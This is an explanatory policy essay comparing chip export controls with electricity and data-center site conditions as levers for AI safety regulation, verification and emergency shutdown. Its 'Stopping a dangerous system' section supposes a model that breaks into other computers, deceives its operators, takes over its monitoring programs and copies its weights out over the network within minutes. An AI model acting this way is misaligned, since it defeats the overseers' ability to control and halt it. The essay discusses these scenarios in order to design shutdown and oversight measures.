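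Congress could close the gap with a new law, such as one requiring a licence to operate more than a certain amount of computing power. A rule that covered only sales would miss Google's own chips and all the chips that developers already have.

Existing laws offer only partial substitutes. President Biden's 2023 requirement to report large clusters relied on the Defense Production Act, which is better suited to collecting information and prioritizing military orders than to licensing AI. Import law is another possibility, because most AI chips enter the United States from Taiwan. The January 2026 tariff on advanced chips exempts those for American data centers, and a president might try to limit that exemption to developers that accept safety terms such as model testing. A court could well question whether such terms are related to imports.

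Ball argues that restricting computing power at home would be senseless, because export controls exist to deny AI capabilities to adversaries. He also warns that requiring chips to monitor what they compute would create a security weakness in every American data center. These are good arguments against cutting off American developers and against that kind of monitoring, but they don't rule out a licence that almost every serious developer could get by meeting reasonable conditions. Ball does support one domestic bargain, which uses sites and energy rather than chips as leverage. Developers would get faster federal permits for large data centers in return for strict cybersecurity.

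Neither lever can support a broad safety condition at home without new legislation. Energy is closer to ready because developers already have to apply to a utility or permitting office before they can open a site.

### Why electricity stays local, and what doesn't

Electricity travels along wires, loses some energy on the way, and is expensive to store, so nobody can ship a month's supply to a data center overseas. The U.S. power grid connects only to those of Canada and Mexico, and the country trades little electricity with them compared with what it generates.

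Governments can use electricity as leverage where grids cross borders. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on electricity sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York, in response to US tariffs. It suspended the surcharge a day later, after President Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. The United States has a similar power because electricity exporters need permission from the Department of Energy, but it could use that power only against Canada and Mexico.

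Europe's grids are much more closely connected. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, according to McGeady and Riess, who calculate that a one-gigawatt data center running at 70 percent of capacity uses about 6 terawatt-hours a year. The French surplus would supply about 14 such data centers. But EU law limits France's ability to withhold power from its neighbors, and generators elsewhere in Europe could replace some of what it withheld.

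Power equipment is easier to export than electricity. The United States could restrict exports of gas turbines and write a direct product rule for turbines made abroad with American technology. Its direct product rules for Russia and Iran already cover many goods besides electronics. Germany and Japan would have to cooperate, because two of the three main turbine makers are there. Buyers might also get around the rule. In 2017, Siemens turbines meant for a power plant in southern Russia turned up in Crimea despite EU sanctions. The seller keeps some influence after delivery because the parts in a turbine's hottest section wear out within a few years, but withholding replacements would be a slow way to put pressure on an AI developer.

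The United States has little other energy equipment it could withhold. It imports most of its large power transformers. China has more than 80 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity at every main stage of solar panel production, and also leads in batteries. A country that lost access to American turbines could buy Chinese solar panels and batteries, or give up some other use of gas. China's government is therefore more likely than the US government to gain foreign leverage from energy equipment.

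Nuclear power is an exception, because the United States has leverage abroad through reactor technology. Fuel alone gives it little leverage, since Russia has more uranium enrichment capacity than any other country. American law allows significant nuclear exports only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two activities most useful for making a bomb. A South Korean company then built the Emirates' reactors, which now supply 5.6 gigawatts, but the project also needed American approval because the design came partly from American technology.

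The parallel with AI is close, because the United States used American technology inside a foreign company's product to secure a lasting safety promise from a third country. But that promise concerned the nuclear technology itself. It would be harder to persuade a country to accept rules on AI models in return for a reactor, especially when Russia, China and France also build reactors. A new reactor also takes about a decade to build, so offering one would give no leverage over a data center due next year.

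**Financing** foreign energy projects gives the US similarly limited leverage. The US Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation attach environmental and social conditions to their loans for these projects, and could in principle add rules for data centers that use the power. This might matter in a country with few other lenders, but the countries attracting the largest AI projects, such as France and the Emirates, can pay for their own power plants.

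An energy condition can also have effects abroad without any exports, because a condition on an American site can apply to every model the developer runs there, including models it trained in another country. President Biden's order on federal land would have worked this way. The United States has about half of the world's data center capacity, so a large developer could hardly avoid running its models there. Such a condition would reach foreign training by companies that depend on American sites, but not by a Chinese developer that doesn't depend on them.

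### What the Gulf agreements got in return for chips

The United Arab Emirates is a useful test because it has plenty of energy and money but no advanced chip industry. McGeady and Riess describe plans there for 5 gigawatts of new gas power and a 1-gigawatt solar and battery project. If electricity were the most important input, the Emirates could have built large AI data centers on their own terms.

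Instead they negotiated with Washington. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, which would meet American security standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The Emirates also promised to keep American technology from being diverted, and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* dates the first 500 megawatts to 2026.

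In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, the Emirates' main AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each company may receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it meets security and reporting conditions.

The United States eased its chip export rules for the Emirates on 10 July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, the local subsidiaries of certain American cloud companies, and two Emirati AI companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status* identifies G42 as one of the two.

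Those two companies have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define that phrase. If BIS's chip controls led them to move their headquarters or ownership to the United States, American law would apply to the companies directly as well as to their chips.

The same rule also makes it easier for approved recipients to import some equipment for oil and gas production and civil nuclear power. So BIS already handles chips and energy technology together, and could attach the same conditions to both.

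The agreements are good evidence that chip controls can impose obligations on foreign sites as well as deny them chips. However, the published terms cover security, diversion, investment and company ownership, not the testing of AI models. The effect of the chips is also hard to separate from that of a wider relationship that includes American military protection. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template for other countries in the region, which would show whether the bargain works elsewhere.

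### China's power supply is out of reach

China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 53 gigawatts, including batteries, according to the US Energy Information Administration. China uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so it added about four times as much capacity relative to its consumption.

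About 435 of China's 540 gigawatts were solar and wind power, which run well below their maximum for most of the year. If solar panels produce an eighth of their maximum on average and wind turbines a quarter, the new ones supply around 70 gigawatts:

315 ÷ 8 + 120 ÷ 4 = about 70 gigawatts

China's electricity use grew by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is as much as 80 one-gigawatt data centers would use in a year, and many times what the AI chips Huawei makes in a year would need. Much of the increase went to factories, homes and electric cars.

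The Chinese government has a strong energy lever over its own AI developers, but no foreign government could make electricity scarce enough to limit them. China builds most of its own power equipment, and if electricity did run short, it could give data centers priority over other users.

### Would strict power conditions move data centers abroad?

Companies move when a government restricts computing. After Singapore paused new data centers, Johor, across the border in Malaysia, went from about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021 to more than a gigawatt built or planned three years later. But Johor was an unusually easy alternative because it is close enough to serve the same customers.

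A developer leaving the United States would give up more. If idle chips cost it $6 billion a year per gigawatt, $100 million of testing and audits would cost as much as about six days of delay at a one-gigawatt site, so a developer wouldn't move a project overseas to avoid them. It could be worth moving to avoid a condition that kept the site idle for six months or capped the size of training runs. But the developer would probably consider a private power plant in Texas before going abroad, unless the condition also covered on-site power.

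Foreign sites also have problems. Irish data centers used 21 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, which helps explain the limits on new ones around Dublin. Cooling accounts for more than 40 percent of the energy that data centers in the Emirates use, according to a survey that McGeady and Riess cite. At that rate, a site there needs 20 to 40 percent more power than Epoch AI assumes for the same computers, though a new building would be more efficient than average. The Gulf is also within range of Iranian missiles. France is perhaps the most serious competitor, with a power surplus, a government that wants the investment, and plans for at least two one-gigawatt AI sites.

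Training is the easiest work to move abroad, because it doesn't have to be near the users. A developer could train a model in France and run it in Virginia. A condition on all models run at American sites would cover that model too.

Chip licences could deal with it too. An American company that moves chips from Taiwan to a site in France is exporting them under US law, even if it owns them throughout. BIS could set the same safety terms for that shipment as the developer would have faced at home. But the rules currently favour American companies abroad.

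| Where a US developer puts its chips | Does it need a licence now? | How the government could add a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no | new act of Congress |
| France, Japan and most close allies | no | new licence requirement for allies |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | no, if the exporter reports shipments monthly | change the exemption for American companies |
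| United Arab Emirates | no, if the company is on the approved list | change the terms of the list |
| Saudi Arabia | yes | write the condition into the licence |

The exemptions make sense for keeping chips from China, because Amazon or Microsoft is less likely than an unknown reseller to let them be diverted there, but they make less sense for stopping developers from avoiding American safety rules, because the companies most able to move abroad need no licence.

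Changing the terms for the Emirates or Malaysia would be fairly simple, but changing them for close allies would be harder. A licence requirement for France and Japan would resemble the AI Diffusion Rule, which those governments' protests helped to defeat. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. An agreement with allies to impose similar conditions on their own data centers would probably last longer, but it would take time to negotiate. Until then, a developer that disliked the conditions on American electricity could take its chips to France without Washington's approval.

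### China's answer: rare earths

When a government applies its controls abroad, it gives other governments a reason to use their own. China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and many other products. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. This was the same kind of authority over foreign products that the United States claims over chips. China also planned to review rare-earth sales for advanced chip production case by case.

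The threat worked quickly. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks. In exchange, China suspended the October controls for a year, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* explains.

The truce is now being extended for short periods. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds that the suspension runs until 10 January 2027 and also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports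 that a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January. The US rule on rented chips took effect ten days after the first of these extensions, and Beijing could retaliate simply by letting a suspension expire.

The older licences from April 2025 remain in force. After another summit in May 2026, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium and neodymium, but it no longer spoke of ending the controls, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. Yttrium matters to both levers because manufacturers use it in coatings that protect gas turbine blades from heat and chipmaking machines from corrosion. A dispute over chips could therefore delay power plants for American data centers.

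A safety condition on a grid connection in Ohio gives China nothing to retaliate against, which is an advantage of a lever that works only at home.

### How much of the claim survives?

An energy lever does mostly stop at the border. No American official can cut off electricity to a data center in China, and the energy exports that might be restricted instead are too slow, too easy to replace or more available from China. The nuclear agreement with the Emirates shows that exports of energy technology can come with a safety promise, but it depended on an unusual technology and a willing partner. The more practical exception is a domestic condition that covers every model a developer runs at its American sites, wherever the model was trained. This would affect American developers' work abroad but not most Chinese developers.

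Chip controls do reach abroad for now, but with more conditions than the claim suggests. US law still applies to a chip from Taiwan after several resales, and the Gulf agreements show that foreign governments will accept obligations to get chips. That reach depends on American technology staying hard to replace, on continued help from the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and on the United States being willing to bear China's retaliation. In October 2025, the United States gave up a new control within weeks. Chip controls have the least legal force in the United States itself, where most of the leading developers are.

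## Which lever suits which safety aim?

Control over power and sites is most useful for making American companies test their models and for shutting down a dangerous model in an emergency. Control over chips is better for slowing a foreign state's AI industry, such as China's. A treaty that requires checking whether China is keeping its promises would need both.

| Aim | What chip controls could do | What power or site conditions could do | How soon |
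|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and security duties at home | tie purchases to the duties, under a new law | tie new sites to the duties, under a new law or a federal lease | one or two years for new sites |
| Emergency shutdown | nothing, until chips have built-in controls | stop a known site | minutes to hours for power |
| Slowing a foreign state | reduce its supply of new chips | very little | months to years |
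| Verifying an agreement | track chips from the factory | check what known sites are doing | inspections at once, chip features in six years or more |

### Testing and security duties at home

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how these duties could develop. A developer would tell the government before starting a very large training run, and later might have to submit a risk assessment for approval. It would protect the model's weights to a set standard. Data centers would report how much computing their customers used and let auditors in. Independent experts would test the model, and a regulator could delay its release. Only participating developers could accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training requires.

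If Congress has to pass a law to attach these duties to chips or electricity, it could instead impose them directly on developers, without involving chip sellers or utilities. A direct law would also still apply if a developer changed its power supply. This is a good argument for putting the duties in a statute, but supply conditions could help enforce them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If idle chips cost $6 billion a year per gigawatt, an idle one-gigawatt site loses that much in an hour and a half. Congress could set larger fines, but a regulator usually seeks a fine after a violation, and the company can contest it for years. A connection condition takes effect before the site opens. Developers should also have to renew their approval regularly, because otherwise the threat ends once the power is on.

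Utilities can't judge the risks of an AI model, but they wouldn't have to if a safety authority certified the developer's testing and security. The utility would check only that the certificate was valid before connecting or expanding the site. If the authority withdrew the certificate, the developer could appeal, and the utility would keep supplying power in the meantime except in an emergency.

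The safety authority would have the harder job. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was still at an early stage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a developer can comply with a technical rule that does little to reduce the risk. A certificate should therefore start with things an auditor can confirm, such as whether outside experts had access to the model and how well the company protects its weights.

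The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop criminal groups and insiders, but according to Belfield, no company met it in 2024. A certificate that required the third level would have left every frontier developer without new power, so regulators would have had to phase in the requirement.

Conditions on grid connections may also push developers toward private gas plants, which cost them little compared with their revenue. A legislature could avoid this by applying the same conditions to any data center above a certain computing capacity, whatever its power source.

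Some American governments already withhold sites, mostly over concerns about electricity bills, the environment and local communities. In March 2026, more than 100 communities had data center moratoriums and 12 states had proposals for statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). By July New York had a one-year moratorium, and *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported fears among AI advocates that Democrats elsewhere would follow. In December a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to New York's governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

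A moratorium gives little leverage over an individual developer, because a careful company loses its site along with a careless one. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable. A certificate would be better for holding a developer accountable, because the developer could get its site by meeting the certificate's terms.

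### Stopping a dangerous system

Suppose a company finds that one of its models is breaking into other computers and can't regain control of the model. The data center's operator should act first, because it can stop individual jobs without interrupting other customers. The government needs to cut the power only if the operator can't or won't act.

A ban on chip sales would come too late, since the chips are already running. Chips with built-in licences could eventually help. If each licence lasted 30 days and the expiry dates were evenly spread, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the government stopped renewing licences. Remote disablement would be quicker, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that it needs more research and would face strong objections from countries that import chips.

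Electricity has another advantage here, because a switch can be separate from the software. An AI system might deceive its operators or take over the programs that monitor it, but it would still depend on circuit breakers, cooling and people who refuel the generators. This dependence might delay a dangerous system and give people more time to notice it. However, the shutdown equipment must not be on a network that the system can reach, and a breaker that someone has to operate by hand is safer. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controls of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and a well-placed AI system might try something similar.

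The operator should also disconnect the network before the power. A two-terabyte model can leave over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

A 300-megawatt site may need 15 minutes to shut down without disturbing the grid, which is long enough to send out five copies of an AI model. A power cut at one site won't stop copies already running elsewhere, and the US government can't order a power cut at a foreign site.

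Officials would therefore need to know in advance where each important model runs, how long the backup generators last, and which hospitals or banks share the building. Developers could provide this information as a condition of grid connection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. It lists emergency response plans among the questions that still need research.

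A government could abuse the power to shut down AI developers by cutting off a company that criticised it or competed with a favoured firm. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In a domestic emergency, the safety authority could certify the danger, a different official could order the cut, and a court could review it within days. The order should expire unless the court extends it. These steps take time, so the law might let officials order an immediate network disconnection while they seek approval to cut the electricity.

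### Slowing a foreign state's programme

Chip controls are by far the best lever for this aim. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Electricity has far more suppliers than either, and China controls its own supply.

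How much time could the controls buy? Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a Chinese programme had only a twenty-fifth of the computing power, the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's this year, and waited for better methods to make up the difference, the delay would be

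log 25 ÷ log 3 = about 2.9 years

The real delay is shorter because Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips and can learn from published research. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Automated AI research could shorten the delay further by speeding up the search for better methods.

Stricter export controls don't always slow a rival more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while lax ones let smuggling continue. The model's best policy is in between and keeps compliance costs manageable for exporters.

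Conditions on electricity and site access could still provide leverage in other countries if the governments there imposed them. Malaysia, for instance, could refuse grid power to a data center built for a Chinese developer, even if the chips had arrived legally. But Malaysia earns money from these projects, so its government may not want to.

A delay makes the world safer only if someone uses the time well, for example to test models or negotiate. If American developers simply pull further ahead, the Chinese government may work harder to catch up and be less willing to accept limits.

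### Verifying an international agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. National AI safety institutes would first agree on how to test frontier models. The agency would turn their methods into common standards and check that members followed them, at first through documents and remote monitoring, and eventually through inspections. It would also help members share the benefits of AI.

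Access to chips would give countries a reason to join. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks a chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Stockpiling chips wouldn't let a country ignore the agency for long, because they soon fall behind the newest ones.

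Belfield concedes that the plan could encourage smuggling, create a privileged group of countries and increase tension with China. But the existing export controls have similar effects, and the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. Belfield thought there was little smuggling, which now looks too optimistic because SemiAnalysis believes 1.5 gigawatts of chips have reached China. Belfield also worried that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent conditions on their chips, but companies in both countries have since accepted some.

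Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies, without China. Access to chips would give Beijing little reason to join, since it has kept out most of the H200s it could have had this year. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that starts with the United States and China and relies on their shared fear of superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

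The limit of 16 is easier to understand with some arithmetic. If the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, a hidden group of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in only a week. With cooling and other equipment, they draw about 30 kilowatts, so no utility could pick them out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of computing that matters falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Chip tracking doesn't depend on the size of the site, so finding small sites would have to rely mostly on it.

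Electricity is more useful at sites that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that could check whether declared work is genuine and whether the operator is doing anything else. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, network taps could copy the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters could measure how hard they are working. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They would then compare the computing that the declared work required with the total estimated from the sensor readings, and a large difference would suggest undeclared work.

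*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic so that both sides can check it later. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the traffic. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but very slow ones to everything else. A model's text answers would get through easily, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. Inspectors would need physical access, but not the developer's code.

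If inspectors still can't tell what some chips are doing, the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require the operator to turn those chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This may be the best use of electricity in a treaty, because chips can't train anything without power, whereas inspectors may disagree about whether a power trace shows training.

Inspectors, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start almost immediately. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade the chip features and site equipment until researchers make substantial progress. The chip features could also arrive too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that chipmaking may stay concentrated only until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

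The agreement carries a greater danger of abuse than a domestic certificate because it involves tracking researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, superintelligent AI could give perhaps one to ten people unprecedented power. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. They would reduce the risk of abuse through joint international control, narrow powers and transparency. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months, but the agreement's limit of 16 H100s would affect many university laboratories.

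### Combining the two levers

Advocates of energy levers mostly see them as an extra layer of protection, since chip controls, laboratory oversight and model testing can all fail. They argue that failures of energy controls and chip controls would be only partly correlated. A developer that has stockpiled or smuggled chips still needs power for them, and one with its own gas plant still needs new chips.

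The benefit depends on how closely the failures are related. Suppose a chip control misses a violator with probability *p* and an energy control with probability *q*. If *r* is the correlation between the failures, then

chance that both miss = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose the chip control has a 30 percent chance of missing a developer (*p*) and the energy control has a 50 percent chance (*q*). If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both controls miss is 15 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 22 percent. If everyone who escapes the chip control also escapes the energy control, it is 30 percent, the same as with the chip control alone.

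The correlation between failures of the two levers is probably low for American developers, who need both new chips and large sites. It is much higher for a Chinese developer using domestic chips on a Chinese grid, or for anyone whose dangerous model can run on a few machines.

The advocates suggest starting with disclosure. A company that applied for a very large connection would report who owned the site, who its main customers were, whether it would train frontier models, and how to shut it down. Companies that gave good answers could get a faster connection or a supply that the utility rarely interrupts, so regulators could influence them without refusing power.

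Advocates of using electricity as leverage acknowledge several problems with it. Energy agencies may lack authority over AI, and companies may lobby for high thresholds and exemptions until the rules have little effect. Developers may go off the grid, split their work among sites or move abroad. A power cut can harm other users, and governments could misuse customer reports for surveillance or censorship. The advocates therefore call for more research before anyone commits to a particular policy.

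One design would use a single safety certificate for both levers. A developer would need it to open a large data center in Ohio and to export its chips to a site in Malaysia. The utility and BIS would each check the certificate, so the developer couldn't avoid the duties by choosing the other site. Congress would have to create the domestic condition, while BIS could probably write the foreign one into its licenses.

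This design would leave some gaps, because a developer could still build in France or another close ally, where it needs no chip licence now. A Chinese developer that can't get a licence on any terms would also have no reason to seek a certificate. The government could offer licences to certified foreign developers, but that would conflict with the aim of slowing China down.

The moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 combines the levers more bluntly. It would stop new AI data centers in the United States and ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards. The House version also covers expansions of existing data centers, according to Ocasio-Cortez's office. The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to the Washington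 Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

The export ban would make it harder for developers to avoid the moratorium by moving abroad. But the safeguards would have to protect workers and the environment as well as ensure that AI is safe, and perhaps few countries would qualify. At home, the bill would put pressure on the industry as a whole, because companies that now lobby against AI legislation would need Congress to pass some before they could build again. No developer could get a new site by behaving well. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).
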